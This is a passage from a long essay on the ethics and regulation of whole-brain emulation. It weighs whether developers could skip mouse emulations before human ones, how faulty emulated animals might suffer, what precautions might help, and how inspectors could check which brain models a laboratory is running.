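| Learning how structure predicts function | No | Tissue that researchers record and then scan |
| Showing that a scan captures memories | Probably not | Reading a known memory from a preserved brain |
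| Checking that a whole brain behaves correctly | Yes | Models of single regions, for part of the job |
| Finding faults before a person is at stake | Yes | A human emulation under simulated anaesthesia, for part of the job |

A developer would have little reason to skip the mouse except to comply with a ban. Schons estimates that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, so skipping a mouse emulation that costs about $1 billion would save a few per cent and put the rest of the money at much greater risk.

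### Would rules learned in flies and fish work in people?

As described earlier, Zanichelli and colleagues want to find a rule in worms, flies and fish that predicts a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, then use it to fill in what nobody can record in a mammal. The rule has the form

*b* = *h*(*s*, *m*)

where *b* is the neuron's behaviour, *s* its shape and connections, and *m* its molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues call the mouse the "critical test case" for this approach. A developer who skipped the mouse would be betting that *h* is the same in a fly or fish as in a person, and that the small animals' neurons are varied enough to reveal it.

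Some of *h* surely carries over. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out their equations for the nerve impulse in 1952 from the giant nerve fibre of a squid, and modellers still use equations of the same form for mammalian neurons, with different parameter values.

Other rules fail when applied to a different species. Glutamate is the main excitatory transmitter in the mammalian cortex, but in the fly's brain it often inhibits. A rule learned from flies that predicted a synapse's effect from its transmitter alone would mistake excitation for inhibition across most of the human cortex. A rule that also used the receptor would do better, because the fly's receptor lets through different ions. The more molecular detail a rule uses, the more likely it is to work in another species, but most connectomes contain very little of that detail.

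Even within one species, wiring alone can be misleading. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, modelled the part of the fly's brain that links odours to reward and punishment. The model learned 60 odours in turn, and Liu compared the real wiring with a version that had some connections swapped. When each version used its own best settings, the real wiring scored 9 percentage points higher on memory. But a connectome doesn't show how active each type of cell is. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with recordings from living flies, the real wiring scored 9 points lower than the shuffled version. At the activity levels the recordings suggest, the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all.

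Living flies do learn, so the model must be missing something. Two other results held up however Liu tuned the models. Learning improved when reward and punishment signals stayed separate, and the fly's compass could hold a heading only with its real layout. A wiring map therefore supports some conclusions about function but not others, and someone with only a human map would have trouble telling which ones it supports.

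Mammals also differ among themselves. Macaque neurons, for example, receive far fewer synapses than mouse neurons. *Cross-Species Transfer Learning for Electrophysiology-to-Transcriptomics Mapping in Cortical GABAergic Interneurons* (2026) notes that some inhibitory neurons have diverged between species in shape, electrical behaviour and gene activity. Its method trains a program on plentiful mouse recordings, then adjusts it with scarcer human ones. This seems a more promising way to reach humans than applying a fish's rule directly, and it needs mouse tissue but no emulated mouse.

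Schons calls the idea of inferring activity from structure speculative and surprisingly underexplored. Studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data such inference would require.

### Testing without a running animal

The best available test of whether rules learned in fish transfer to mice uses the MICrONS cube of mouse cortex, because researchers recorded its neurons' activity before scanning them. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) reports both activity and wiring for about 12,000 excitatory neurons. Someone could use a rule learned in fish to predict how those neurons should respond to a film, then compare the predictions with the recordings. A clear failure would be a strong warning against skipping the mouse. Success would be encouraging but would cover only excitatory neurons in the visual cortex.

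Researchers can map human brain tissue removed during surgery. The largest piece mapped in similar detail is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex from an epilepsy operation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that software found about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses in it. The original data release included only 104 proofread neurons, or 0.65% of the total.

An expert took more than 3.5 hours to proofread each neuron. At that rate, and at 2,000 working hours a year, proofreading the rest of the sample would take about 28 person-years, and a whole human brain would take about 150 million. Even with the 80-fold reduction that Schons attributes to Google's PATHFINDER, the human brain would still take nearly two million person-years. Skipping the mouse would not reduce this work, and mapping mice is one of the best ways to improve the software.

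The human sample also has no recordings of activity to match its wiring. Researchers can record activity in slices of surgical tissue, which stay alive for a while outside the body. They inject current into a neuron to see how it fires, or stimulate one cell and measure the effect on another. If they then scanned the same slice, they could test the rule *h* on human neurons directly, though not in a working brain.

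During some operations, surgeons can insert a fine probe that records up to about 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes. In one study, researchers recorded from a total of 685 neurons while eight people listened to speech, and found that individual neurons responded to particular consonants, vowels or changes in pitch. Researchers could give a model of that part of the brain the same sentences as input and check whether its neurons responded to similar features, which they could not do with recordings from mice. But it is hard to tell which cell produced which signal on a probe, so they would probably have to compare the model with the recordings as a group rather than neuron by neuron.

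Another approach uses no living tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested growing virtual neurons on a computer, cutting them into virtual slices, and seeing whether reconstruction software could recover the original network. The Carboncopies Foundation has turned this idea into the Brain Emulation Challenge, which it was preparing to launch in December 2025. The foundation generates a synthetic brain and the data that researchers would get from examining it. Entrants build a working model from the data, and the organisers compare it with the original, which they know completely.

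This can reveal mistakes that nobody could find in real tissue, where the right answer is unknown. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) says there is no validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons, so there are presumably many mistakes to find. However, a synthetic brain contains only what its designers thought to include. If real neurons depend on something undiscovered, a method could do perfectly in the challenge and still fail on a person.

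The foundation also helps run a $100,000 prize for reading a memory from a preserved brain. The winner must work out a "non-trivial" memory, or something else the animal learned, from a static map of its synapses. At an event in November 2025, the organisers gave $25,000 each to four papers that had made progress, but the main prize was still unclaimed. The experts there hadn't settled what counts as non-trivial.

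A win would show that scans can capture at least some of what a brain has learned, which is one of the things Sandberg and Bostrom wanted emulated animals to show. It wouldn't show that the memory would work in a running emulation.

Developers could also build a human brain one region at a time. Sandberg and Bostrom recommend starting with the retina because it is well understood and easy to reach. Its output would then provide realistic input for a model of the next stage in the visual pathway, whose output could in turn feed a model of the visual cortex. A model of a retina is very unlikely to feel anything, but feeling becomes harder to rule out as developers add regions. Many faults would appear only when the regions that control arousal, mood and pain were all connected.

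The last test is to ask the emulated person, who, unlike a mouse, could report that their left side feels numb or that they have forgotten their brother. If the emulation copied one individual, friends could ask about shared memories, and the person could have left sealed answers to private questions before dying. These memory checks wouldn't work for the composite of many people that Schons expects first, since there would be no original to compare it with.

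People also make mistakes about their own minds. Some patients blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. An emulation might likewise report that it felt fine when something was badly wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues say that behaviour alone can't confirm that an emulation reproduces the brain's workings, and self-reports are a kind of behaviour.

### Moving the first failures to people

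These methods could replace much of what researchers would learn from emulated animals, but they can't replace practice at emulating a whole mammalian brain. Without that practice, the first emulations of whole mammalian brains to go wrong would be human, and the first emulated people might wake up confused or in pain. Medical ethics has long discouraged experimenting on people before animals. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, requires experiments on people to build on the results of animal experiments.

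In Bradley and Saad's story, the first human emulation passes through states like dreaming or psychosis even though the company has already emulated several animals. This could mean that skipping the animals would make things even worse, or that emulating them did little to prepare the company for emulating a human.

How much they would help depends on how many faults the species share. An animal stage reduces the total harm if

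human failures avoided > *w* × animal failures added

where *w* is how much an animal's bad experience matters compared with a person's. Suppose that going straight to humans would take 1,000 faulty runs, while a mouse stage would add 5,000 faulty runs of mice. Suppose too that the runs are equally long and the two kinds of emulation are equally likely to feel. With the earlier assumption that a mouse's suffering matters a tenth as much as a person's, the mouse runs count as 500 human ones. If the mice exposed 60% of the faults in advance, they would prevent 600 human failures and the mouse stage would be slightly better. If they exposed only 20%, skipping it would be better.

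The numbers are invented, and most people would give the mouse a much lower weight than a tenth, which would strengthen the case for a rehearsal. I guess that mouse emulations would expose many of the faults in software, tuning and neuron models, but few of those in language or self-awareness.

The usual reply is that a person can consent in advance and say what is wrong, as the nursing student in Oregon argued about ordinary research. A badly damaged emulation can do neither. Gizmodo reports the worry that an emulation might have a life not worth experiencing or be unable to express its wishes. Sandberg has raised this problem too, telling Live Science that we would have to care for any brain-damaged emulations that came from flawed early scans.

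That duty would make human failures harder to deal with than animal ones. Developers normally improve a model by discarding versions that don't work, and the Carboncopies Foundation lists the ethics of discarding imperfect emulations among the open questions. Few people would object to deleting a failed mouse emulation, but deleting a confused emulated person who might have recovered could amount to killing them. Keeping every failed version running could prolong its suffering.

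Developers could reduce the danger by keeping a human emulation under simulated anaesthesia until its activity resembled that of an anaesthetised patient. A volunteer could also leave instructions about when to stop. Both precautions seem worth having, but some faults wouldn't appear until the emulation woke.

Skipping the mouse therefore looks considerably more dangerous than emulating it first. The case for emulating a chimpanzee is much weaker, because Sandberg and Bostrom ask only for a large mammal, and a macaque could serve most of that purpose.

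### What skipping would do to each rule

The table assumes that a ban on running emulations would still let researchers record living animals and map their brains.

| Rule | Would going straight to humans be lawful? | Would it be feasible? | Would it be safer? | Would the rule defeat itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on emulating non-human vertebrates | Yes | Perhaps, using flies, recorded tissue and models of single regions | No | Yes |
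| Ban on emulating great apes only | Yes | Yes, if monkey emulations work | About as safe | No |
| Ban on models with 70 million neurons or more | No | Hard, with no whole mouse to test | No | No |
| Ban on emulating any sentience candidate | No | Very hard, since even the fly is off limits | No | No |
| Moratorium until 2050 | Not before 2050 | More likely by then | No | Possibly, once it ends |
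| Licence | Only with permission | Depends on the evidence | Only if other tests could replace the animals | No, if it covers humans |

The ban on emulating non-human vertebrates has by far the worst result, because it would shift suffering from emulated animals to emulated humans, whose suffering most people care about most. Lawmakers could pass such a ban by accident if they copied the European or British definition of a protected animal, because both leave out humans. A company could then legally emulate flies, study mouse tissue and make a human brain its first complete mammalian emulation.

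Adding humans to the list would close the gap, but it would also make all human emulation illegal. Some supporters of a halt would welcome that, while people who want human emulation would oppose it. Lawmakers who didn't want to go that far could require a licence for human emulation at least as strict as the one for mice.

A fixed moratorium has a similar weakness on a longer timescale. When it ended, human emulation might be feasible, but nobody would have experience running an emulation of a whole mammal brain. A company could decide to start with a person as the quickest way to catch up. To prevent that, the moratorium would have to end in stages, allowing anaesthetised mouse emulations first and human emulations only after a separate decision.

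Licensing is the only rule in the table that would let a regulator adapt its requirements to the evidence. The regulator could require a developer to predict the activity of human tissue that wasn't used to build the model, recover the network in a synthetic brain, and explain how it had looked for faults that appear only in a whole brain. It wouldn't have to require the emulation of any particular animal, but at present no developer could explain its search for whole-brain faults well without having emulated some animal.

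## How an emulated animal might fare without a body or with a damaged brain

If developers emulate animals to find faults, the first faulty emulations will be of animals. Suppose an emulated mouse can feel. A living laboratory mouse has a body, a cage and usually some company. An early emulated mouse might have none of these, and parts of its brain might be missing or wrongly connected. Nobody knows how that would feel, but people and animals with damaged or isolated brains provide some evidence.

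### No body, or a crude one

A brain that loses contact with its body may still have experiences. Most people who lose a limb still feel it, and many feel pain in it. An emulated mouse without a body might feel similar pain, and it would be missing its whole body rather than one limb. However, signals from the cut nerves seem to cause some phantom pain, and the emulation would have no cut nerves, so it might feel less pain than the comparison with amputees suggests.

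Paralysed patients are a closer match. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) describes severe cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain. Some patients can't move at all and receive very little sensation, so they can appear brain-dead, yet their brain scans look normal. Many report vivid dreams and intense hallucinations as the disease sets in, and some who recover remember being vividly conscious while completely paralysed. The anaesthetic ketamine can also cut people off from their senses, and the experiences it causes are sometimes terrifying.

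Isolation isn't always unpleasant. Many people who pay to float in dark, silent tanks find it relaxing, but they know why it's dark and can get out.

These comparisons work best for an accurate copy of an adult mouse's brain, which would have developed in a body and then suddenly lost it. A crude virtual body could be worse than none. People often feel sick when their eyes and inner ears send conflicting signals about whether they are moving, and such a body might keep a mouse in a similar state for as long as the emulation ran.

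### Missing hunger signals and brain chemicals

A programmer who leaves out a signal from the body may in effect set it to zero, and the absence of a signal can itself affect the brain. Fat cells release a hormone called leptin, and a lack of it makes the brain respond as if the body were starving. Mice that can't make leptin become severely obese, and children with the same rare condition are constantly hungry. An emulated mouse with no leptin might be ravenous, and virtual food might do little to help. This assumes the emulation includes a working hypothalamus, the brain region that responds to these signals. Without one, the mouse might never feel hungry.

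The effects of missing neuromodulators are harder to judge. Mice bred to lack dopamine barely move and will starve with food beside them, though they still prefer sugar water to plain water. They seem to be able to like things but lack the drive to act. An emulated mouse without dopamine might be hungry or in pain and do nothing about it, and an observer could easily mistake its stillness for calm.

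### Wiring errors and seizures

Scanning errors would resemble brain damage, which can cause pain as well as remove it. Some people develop constant burning pain after a stroke damages the thalamus, which relays sensation to the cortex. An emulation with a similar fault could be in pain even if nothing hurt its virtual body. But unlike stroke damage, scanning errors would be scattered across the brain, so they might be more likely to disrupt brain function generally than to produce one specific symptom.

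Small errors in modelling a brain's chemistry could also affect how much an emulated animal suffers. *The Mousing Problem* (2026) uses genetically engineered mice to argue that the method of making a brain more intelligent determines how much it can suffer. The "Doogie" mouse, for example, makes extra amounts of part of a receptor involved in learning. It learns faster than ordinary mice, but later experiments found that it also has more lasting pain after inflammation. A modeller who set one receptor's activity slightly too high could produce a similar result without knowing it.

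Too much excitation would cause seizures. Sandberg said in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* that the equivalent of an epileptic seizure would suggest that an emulation wasn't conscious, but would also be closer to "something that might be worrisome". Experience with human patients supports both points, since a seizure that spreads through the whole brain normally wipes out awareness, but one that stays in the temporal lobe can leave a person awake and intensely afraid.

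### No learning, and constant restarts

A mouse in a new cage is usually anxious at first and settles down as it learns that nothing bad happens, so an emulated mouse whose neural connections never change might never settle. Clive Wearing, a British musician who lost almost all ability to form new memories after a brain infection in 1985, filled diaries with entries saying he had just woken up for the first time. Wearing could still learn some habits, so a mouse that learned nothing would be worse off in that respect. But switching off learning might also spare the mouse some suffering, because it couldn't become traumatised or develop the lasting oversensitivity that can follow an injury.

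Pausing an emulation probably wouldn't feel like anything. People often wake from general anaesthesia with no sense that time has passed, and a paused emulation has no activity at all. Starting one is more dangerous, because some patients, especially young children, come round from anaesthesia confused and agitated. If an emulated mouse spent its first two minutes in that state, splitting an hour-long run into twelve five-minute runs would increase the bad time from two minutes to 24. Resetting the mouse after each run would erase its memory of those minutes but wouldn't undo them. Developers could avoid most of this by saving the mouse once it had calmed down and starting later runs from that file.

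### The pig brain experiment

Researchers have already faced a version of this problem in living tissue. Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019), in *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, used 32 pig brains from a food processing facility, according to ScienceAlert, so no pig died for the research. Four hours after the pigs died, the team connected the brains to a system called BrainEx, which pumped an oxygen-carrying fluid through the blood vessels in pulses like a heartbeat. Over the next six hours, circulation returned, fewer cells died than in untreated brains, and cells began using energy again. Neurons in samples taken from the brains could still fire.

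The team took precautions so that no brain would wake up. The fluid contained a drug that suppressed neural activity, electrodes monitored each brain, and the researchers had anaesthetics ready. Vrselja told Medical News Today that they never saw the kind of organised activity associated with awareness.

That is reassuring about those brains, but Bayne and colleagues point out that the drug might explain the lack of brain-wide electrical activity. Earlier researchers had kept isolated guinea pig brains cold, without such drugs, and found that signals still passed through chains of neurons and that connections could still change. According to The Transmitter, the BrainEx researchers planned longer experiments to test whether consciousness could return, and would quickly suppress it if it did.

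Long and Resnik (2025), in *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, go further and recommend keeping such brains under anaesthesia throughout, using as few as possible, and expecting researchers to show that their methods are safe. They also suggest opioids to prevent loneliness and boredom, and a cingulotomy, which damages a small region involved in the unpleasantness of pain. They admit that these precautions could backfire. A brain might build up tolerance to the anaesthetic and wake without anyone noticing, or an opioid might cause nausea that the brain could not show.

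Precautions like these would be easier to apply to an emulation. Developers could keep early versions under simulated anaesthesia. They could also program an emulation to pause immediately, without waiting for a drug to take effect, if organised activity appeared earlier than expected.

### Could a broken brain feel anything?

Bayne and colleagues define an *island of awareness* as a stream of consciousness that isn't shaped by sensory input and can't be expressed through movement. They think such islands might occur in isolated brains like the pigs', in organoids, and in children who have had a hemispherotomy. In this operation for severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect a damaged hemisphere from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The other hemisphere remains conscious, but the disconnected one can't report anything.

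In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) recorded brain waves from ten children before surgery that isolated a hemisphere or a large part of one, and again six months to three years afterwards. Although the children were awake, the isolated cortex in all ten had shifted towards the pattern of deep sleep. The main cause seems to be the loss of input from deeper structures that normally keep the cortex awake.

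This is the best evidence, though not conclusive, that badly broken emulations will mostly feel nothing. The cortex seems to fall into something like deep sleep by default, and an early emulation may well lack what it needs to stay awake. But a survey that Colombo and colleagues cite found no conscious experience in about 70% of cases of the deepest sleep, leaving a substantial minority in which there may have been some. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* also reports that a network normally active during daydreaming keeps working after the operation, although that network can stay active under anaesthesia too.

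The opposite worry is that a partly working emulation could be in distress but unable to express it or escape. The paralysed patients show that a living brain can be conscious in that position. In a related argument from 2003 that io9 quotes, Metzinger compared the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had deliberately engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits. He argued that the machines would feel those deficits and have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee.

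Both views could be right about different versions. Suppose a team makes 1,000 faulty versions of a mouse, and 950 fall silent, show only slow waves or have seizures that end awareness. The remaining 50 would still far outnumber the one version that worked. Developers would also discard the silent and seizing versions and build on those that nearly worked, so the later failures would be the most likely to feel something. Distress seems a more likely result than unusual contentment, though a fault could conceivably cause either, because a brain has many alarm signals for missing food, air or control.

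Bayne and colleagues ask how anyone might communicate with an island of awareness. Developers can make this easier by adding an output to the emulation. Laboratory staff judge pain in living mice partly from facial signs such as narrowed eyes. Giving every emulated mammal a working virtual face, even when the experiment didn't need one, would let some distress show. A face wouldn't help a mouse whose brain was too damaged to move it.

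### Painkillers that spoil the experiment

Sandberg told Ars Technica that the virtual painkillers mentioned earlier could be "way better than real painkillers". Leaving out pain signals should prevent pain from a virtual injury, but it wouldn't stop hunger, fear, or pain that begins inside a damaged brain, as happens in some stroke patients. Other protections would prevent more kinds of suffering but interfere with more research.

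| Protection | What it might prevent | What research it would spoil |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out incoming pain signals | Pain from virtual injuries | Studies of injury and of learning from punishment |
| Silencing a region that makes pain distressing | Distress from pain, wherever it starts | Some studies of attention and decisions, which involve the same region |
| Virtual opioids | Pain, and perhaps loneliness | Studies of mood and memory |
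| Keeping the mouse permanently fed and watered | Hunger and thirst | Many trained tasks, because mice work for food or water |
| Constant anaesthesia | Probably most experience | Anything that needs a waking mouse |

A study of vision could omit pain signals, though many studies of pain would need them. If a team studying vision silenced a whole brain region in the emulation, it could check whether this had distorted the results by comparing the emulation with living mice with the same region silenced.

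For pain research, developers could still leave the pain circuits off during tuning and switch them on only for an approved experiment. But the circuits would be untested the first time they were switched on, and the animal might feel the result.

Sandberg also wants emulated animals to have a high quality of life, and io9 raises the possibility that ordinary virtual worlds would bore them. Mice are social, so a good virtual cage would probably need other mice. If those were also full emulations, adding them would at least double the number of animals that could suffer.

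### Pausing, storing and deleting copies

*Can software suffer?* (2014) lists Sandberg's questions about copies, such as what happens if someone "kills" one version and leaves others running. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always ends experience and identity irreversibly. An emulation restored from a backup after being deleted loses only its memories since the backup. Sandberg describes this as a partial death that doesn't seem as bad.

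Losing an hour of memory hardly seems to harm a mouse. Deleting the only copy of an emulated mouse is more serious, because it ends any good life the mouse might have had. But laboratories already kill living mice routinely, and if the emulated mouse's life was mostly distress, deletion would be a kindness. BioEdge asks whether deleting copy after copy would respect the software's dignity. That question matters more for an emulated person, because a person might object to being deleted.

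A stored mouse emulation feels nothing, so storage does no direct harm. But someone might later run the file without knowing what is wrong with it. A laboratory that finds strong signs of suffering should therefore delete the runnable copy and keep a description of the fault, unless it has a realistic plan to repair the emulation.

Philosophers disagree about whether two identical emulations run in parallel contain twice the suffering of one. Counting both, as suggested earlier, still makes sense, because even slight differences in random background activity would soon make them diverge.

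### Giving someone else the power to stop

All these protections depend on the people who control the computer. Chomanski uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one being is vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it. An emulated mouse depends in this way on its developer for its food, surroundings and continued experience.

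To test whether creating such a being is wrong, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child. One person would hold a remote control over the child's moods, personality and survival. Accepting would be fine if everyone could be relied on to act justly, but wrong if everyone were cruel. In the real world, the answer depends on what keeps the person with the remote control from abusing it. So emulations need institutions that protect them even when the people running those institutions are selfish or ignorant.

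Chomanski doubts that the obvious institutions would protect emulations. Interest groups can capture licensing bodies, several studies found that child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little good evidence on how well research review boards protect anyone. Emulated people might earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them, or move to a country that treated them better. An emulated mouse could do neither, so Chomanski turns to the lawsuits by outsiders described earlier, and liability insurers might also help limit abuse.

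This is too pessimistic about review boards, because a lack of evidence that they work isn't evidence that they fail. Lawsuits come after the harm, and an outsider would struggle to find out that a mouse without a body was suffering on a private server. Lawsuits would work better if developers had to keep detailed records of every run. The definition of vulnerability also suggests the simpler protection of giving someone outside the project access to the records and the power to pause the emulation.

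### Rules for the first attempts

A rule that took effect only at a set level of fidelity would come too late for many of these animals. It would exempt any mouse model that fell short of a minimal brain emulation, even though such a model could be in more distress than a successful one. A successful emulation would eat, explore and react when something hurt, so an inspector could compare it with a living mouse, but a failed one might do none of these things.

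A rule that covered only models with both learning and a punishment signal would also miss an emulated mouse that can't learn because its connections are fixed, even though it might still be frightened or in pain. For mammals, the trigger shouldn't require learning. The earlier trigger for a waking cortex could apply instead, extended to any attempt to run most of the brain below the cortex, however badly the model worked.

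The review should come before the first run, and the early runs should be short. A regulator could limit a new version to one copy and one simulated second, then allow a run ten times longer each time someone had examined the records. The fifth run would last 10,000 simulated seconds, and the five together would simulate about three hours of a mouse's life. Without a limit, an emulation running faster than real time could suffer for weeks of simulated time if it were left on over a weekend.

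The regulator could relax these limits as emulations improved and their behaviour became easier to interpret. Once laboratories could run good emulations cheaply and in large numbers, the cap on total mouse-years would become the more important protection.

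## How anyone could verify that a line had been crossed

Limits on first runs and total mouse-years work only if a regulator can find out what a laboratory is running. Suppose an inspector has full access to a laboratory's computers and finds a large program that the staff call a neural simulation. The rule determines what the inspector has to prove.

| Rule based on | What the inspector must show | Best evidence | Main difficulty |
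|---|---|---|---|
| Species and age | Which animal supplied the wiring, and how old it was | Scanning records; comparison with published maps | Wiring doesn't reveal an exact age |
| Number of neurons | How many the model contains | The program itself | One unit may stand for many neurons |
| Level of detail | Which biological features the model has, and how accurate they are | The code, then tests against living animals | Accuracy is much harder to check than presence |
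| Behaviour | That the model acts like the living animal | Running it in a body | Training can produce the behaviour without the right brain |
| Sentience | That the model feels | None | No accepted test exists |

The inspector can check species and size without running the model, and so without risk of hurting it. An unaltered copy of a public map would match the original synapse for synapse. A fly would be easy to recognise even if the laboratory had made its own scan, because fly brains, as Mineault notes, are wired very similarly. The inspector would probably have to trust the laboratory's records for the age of a larval fish.

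### The digital sphinx

Behaviour is the most tempting thing to check, because anyone can watch a virtual animal and compare it with a real one. Two weeks after Eon announced its virtual fly, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington posted a study that shows how badly this can go wrong. The journal eLife published it with peer reviews in August 2026 as *The digital sphinx*. The "sphinx" has a worm's brain and a fly's body, which work together in a loop:

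1. The virtual fly's body sends sensory signals to a model of the worm's 302 neurons. The pairing of fly senses with worm neurons is deliberately nonsensical.
2. The worm model responds. Its connections and other settings never change.
3. An ordinary artificial neural network translates the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs.
4. The body moves in a physics simulator, which changes what it senses.

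The team trained the translating network by deep reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error, rewarding it for leg movements closer to a real fly's. The sphinx learned to walk realistically, although worms have no legs.

All the learning took place in the translator. Brunton's team thinks that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons produce activity varied enough that training can turn it into leg movements.

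The reviewers noted that the team hadn't tried a random network. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending and flies walk by rhythmic stepping, so the translator might have used a real rhythm from the worm. One reviewer suspected that visual navigation would be harder to produce this way. The same reviewer asked how the team could have recognised a meaningless model if they hadn't built it to be meaningless, a problem the inspector would also face.

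*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared different networks by training each one to walk in a virtual fly's body and measuring the error in the body's angle.

| Network | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Turning sharply at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Real fly connectome | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Rewired, with the same number of connections per neuron | 7.8° | 13.6° |
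| Conventional artificial network | 6.8° | 13.9° |
| Random connections | 12.1° | 125.4° |

The real wiring worked best, but an inspector watching the rewired fly walk might well notice nothing wrong. The winning model also treated glutamate as excitatory, although it often inhibits neurons in the fly's brain, so good walking didn't depend on getting even this basic property right.

The sphinx shows that matching behaviour can't establish that a model is a copy, so an inspector has to establish that separately. It isn't a counterexample to Birch's argument about emulations, because it isn't a copy of a fly, and walking isn't what makes people suspect that flies feel.

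Training a model to behave in a certain way also makes that behaviour weaker evidence of feeling, as tuning does in the worm models. Birch advises discounting any sign of sentience that a designer may have gamed. If a developer had rewarded an injured virtual mouse for limping, its limp would therefore be very weak evidence of feeling.

A tripwire based on behaviour alone would also miss a faithful emulation of a mouse brain running without a body, even though the emulation might suffer. The same tripwire could require a licence for a system that only imitates an animal's behaviour.

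### Better tests of an emulation

Brain emulation has no standard tests. Zanichelli and colleagues want developers to check neural activity, behaviour and responses to deliberate interference. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a pass mark for both behaviour and internal activity:

difference between model and brain ≤ difference between one brain and another

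This is a sensible standard because a model of a mouse shouldn't have to resemble a particular mouse more closely than other mice do, unless its makers claim to have copied that mouse.

To test internal activity, the inspector would compare the model's predictions with recordings that its makers had never seen. Lueckmann and colleagues, for example, used one of the nine conditions in their zebrafish benchmark only for testing. The recordings need not cover the whole brain. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, a few recorded neurons can be enough to choose between models that have the same wiring but behave differently.

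A good match would show that the model reproduces the animal's activity under those conditions, but not that it does so by the same means. *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes a virtual rat that researchers trained to imitate real rats' movements. The activity in its network fitted recordings from two regions of the rats' brains better than rival models did, although the researchers had not copied any of the brains' wiring. The recordings can also contain mistakes. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) reported in *Author Correction* that a software bug had deleted some spikes from the rat data, and they had to reanalyse the data.

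The inspector could also stimulate or silence chosen neurons in the model and compare the results with the same experiment in living animals, as Shiu's team did with fly feeding. This test is harder to pass by imitation. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) recommends using interventions that the developers left out when fitting the model. Passing would be good evidence that the model shares some of the brain's causal workings, at least in the circuits tested.

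Performance on a task may not show whether a model works like the brain it copies. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which networks with heavily shuffled wiring remembered a heading over 40 steps as well as networks with the real wiring. But only the networks with real wiring showed the ring-shaped pattern of activity expected of a compass. When the researchers silenced one type of neuron in those networks, errors over 200 steps rose from 4–18° to 33–83°. An inspector could check whether silencing the same neurons in living flies had a similar effect.

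Another option is to rewire the model at random and see what changes. If a rewired copy does as well as the original, the exact wiring doesn't matter for that result. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) used this method and found that the general strength of a network's response depended on the number and strength of connections, while the routing of its inputs depended on the exact wiring.

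The result depends on how the inspector does the rewiring. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, evolved virtual foragers with brains based on the fly connectome. Foragers with randomised wiring ended up fitter than those with the real wiring. But standard randomisation had sent almost 11% of the output from smell neurons straight to neurons that control movement, compared with 0.012% in the fly's wiring. When Park kept the connections at the sensory and motor ends intact and randomised only the wiring between them, the advantage largely disappeared.

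Tuning can also create a false result. Developers often adjust a model until the real wiring works, then give the rewired copy the same settings. Liu calculates how large a lead this can give the real wiring when the two are in fact equally good:

false lead = *σ*(1 − *ρ*)*λ*

Here *σ* is how much scores vary between settings, *ρ* is how closely the two wirings' scores rise and fall together, and *λ* grows as the developer keeps a smaller share of the settings. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, *σ* is 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.5. Keeping the best half of the settings then creates a false lead of 0.04, and keeping only the best tenth creates one of about 0.09. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model of fly vision, whose apparent advantage over random wiring changed substantially when the comparison was made fairer.

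The inspector should also test behaviour that the developers never trained. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) warns that a narrow set of tests can let a model with the wrong structure pass. A virtual mouse trained to walk might have to choose between food and a cold floor, or learn that a sound predicts a puff of air. The surroundings should allow several plausible actions, since an animal in a very simple world may have only one thing to do, as the Carboncopies Foundation points out. If the mouse made the same choices as living mice, the brain model would more likely be responsible for its behaviour. But a model fitted to enough data might still generalise to new situations without copying the brain.

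### When a developer wants to fail

Scientists use these tests to show that a model is faithful, but a laboratory trying to avoid a licence would want its model to look unfaithful, and very small changes could be enough. In the compass pilot, changing every connection strength by 1% in the worst direction raised the typical error from 3° to 21°. The laboratory could show an inspector a copy altered in this way and use the original after the inspector left.

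A failed test shouldn't exempt a model that contains most of an animal's wiring. A pass is much more informative than a failure, because nobody is likely to build an accurate emulation by accident. The inspector should choose the file to test from the laboratory's records of past runs and check that it reproduces the saved results.

These tests measure how much a model resembles an animal, not whether it is sentient. A model that passed all of them could still feel nothing if Seth is right that consciousness depends on being alive. A regulator who accepts Birch's or Sandberg's argument can treat the resemblance as a reason for precautions, but more testing won't settle whether the argument is correct. Since the model might be sentient, the inspector should use harmless stimuli wherever possible.

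### Scans are easier to find than runs

Inspectors can test only the models they know about. Mapping a mouse brain is hard to hide, because with current methods it takes dozens of rare electron microscopes, a lot of proofreading and about an exabyte of raw images. It also takes specialists, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

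A finished mouse model would be far easier to hide. It might need one to two terabytes of memory, which would fit in a single server, and from the outside that server would look like any other machine running AI.

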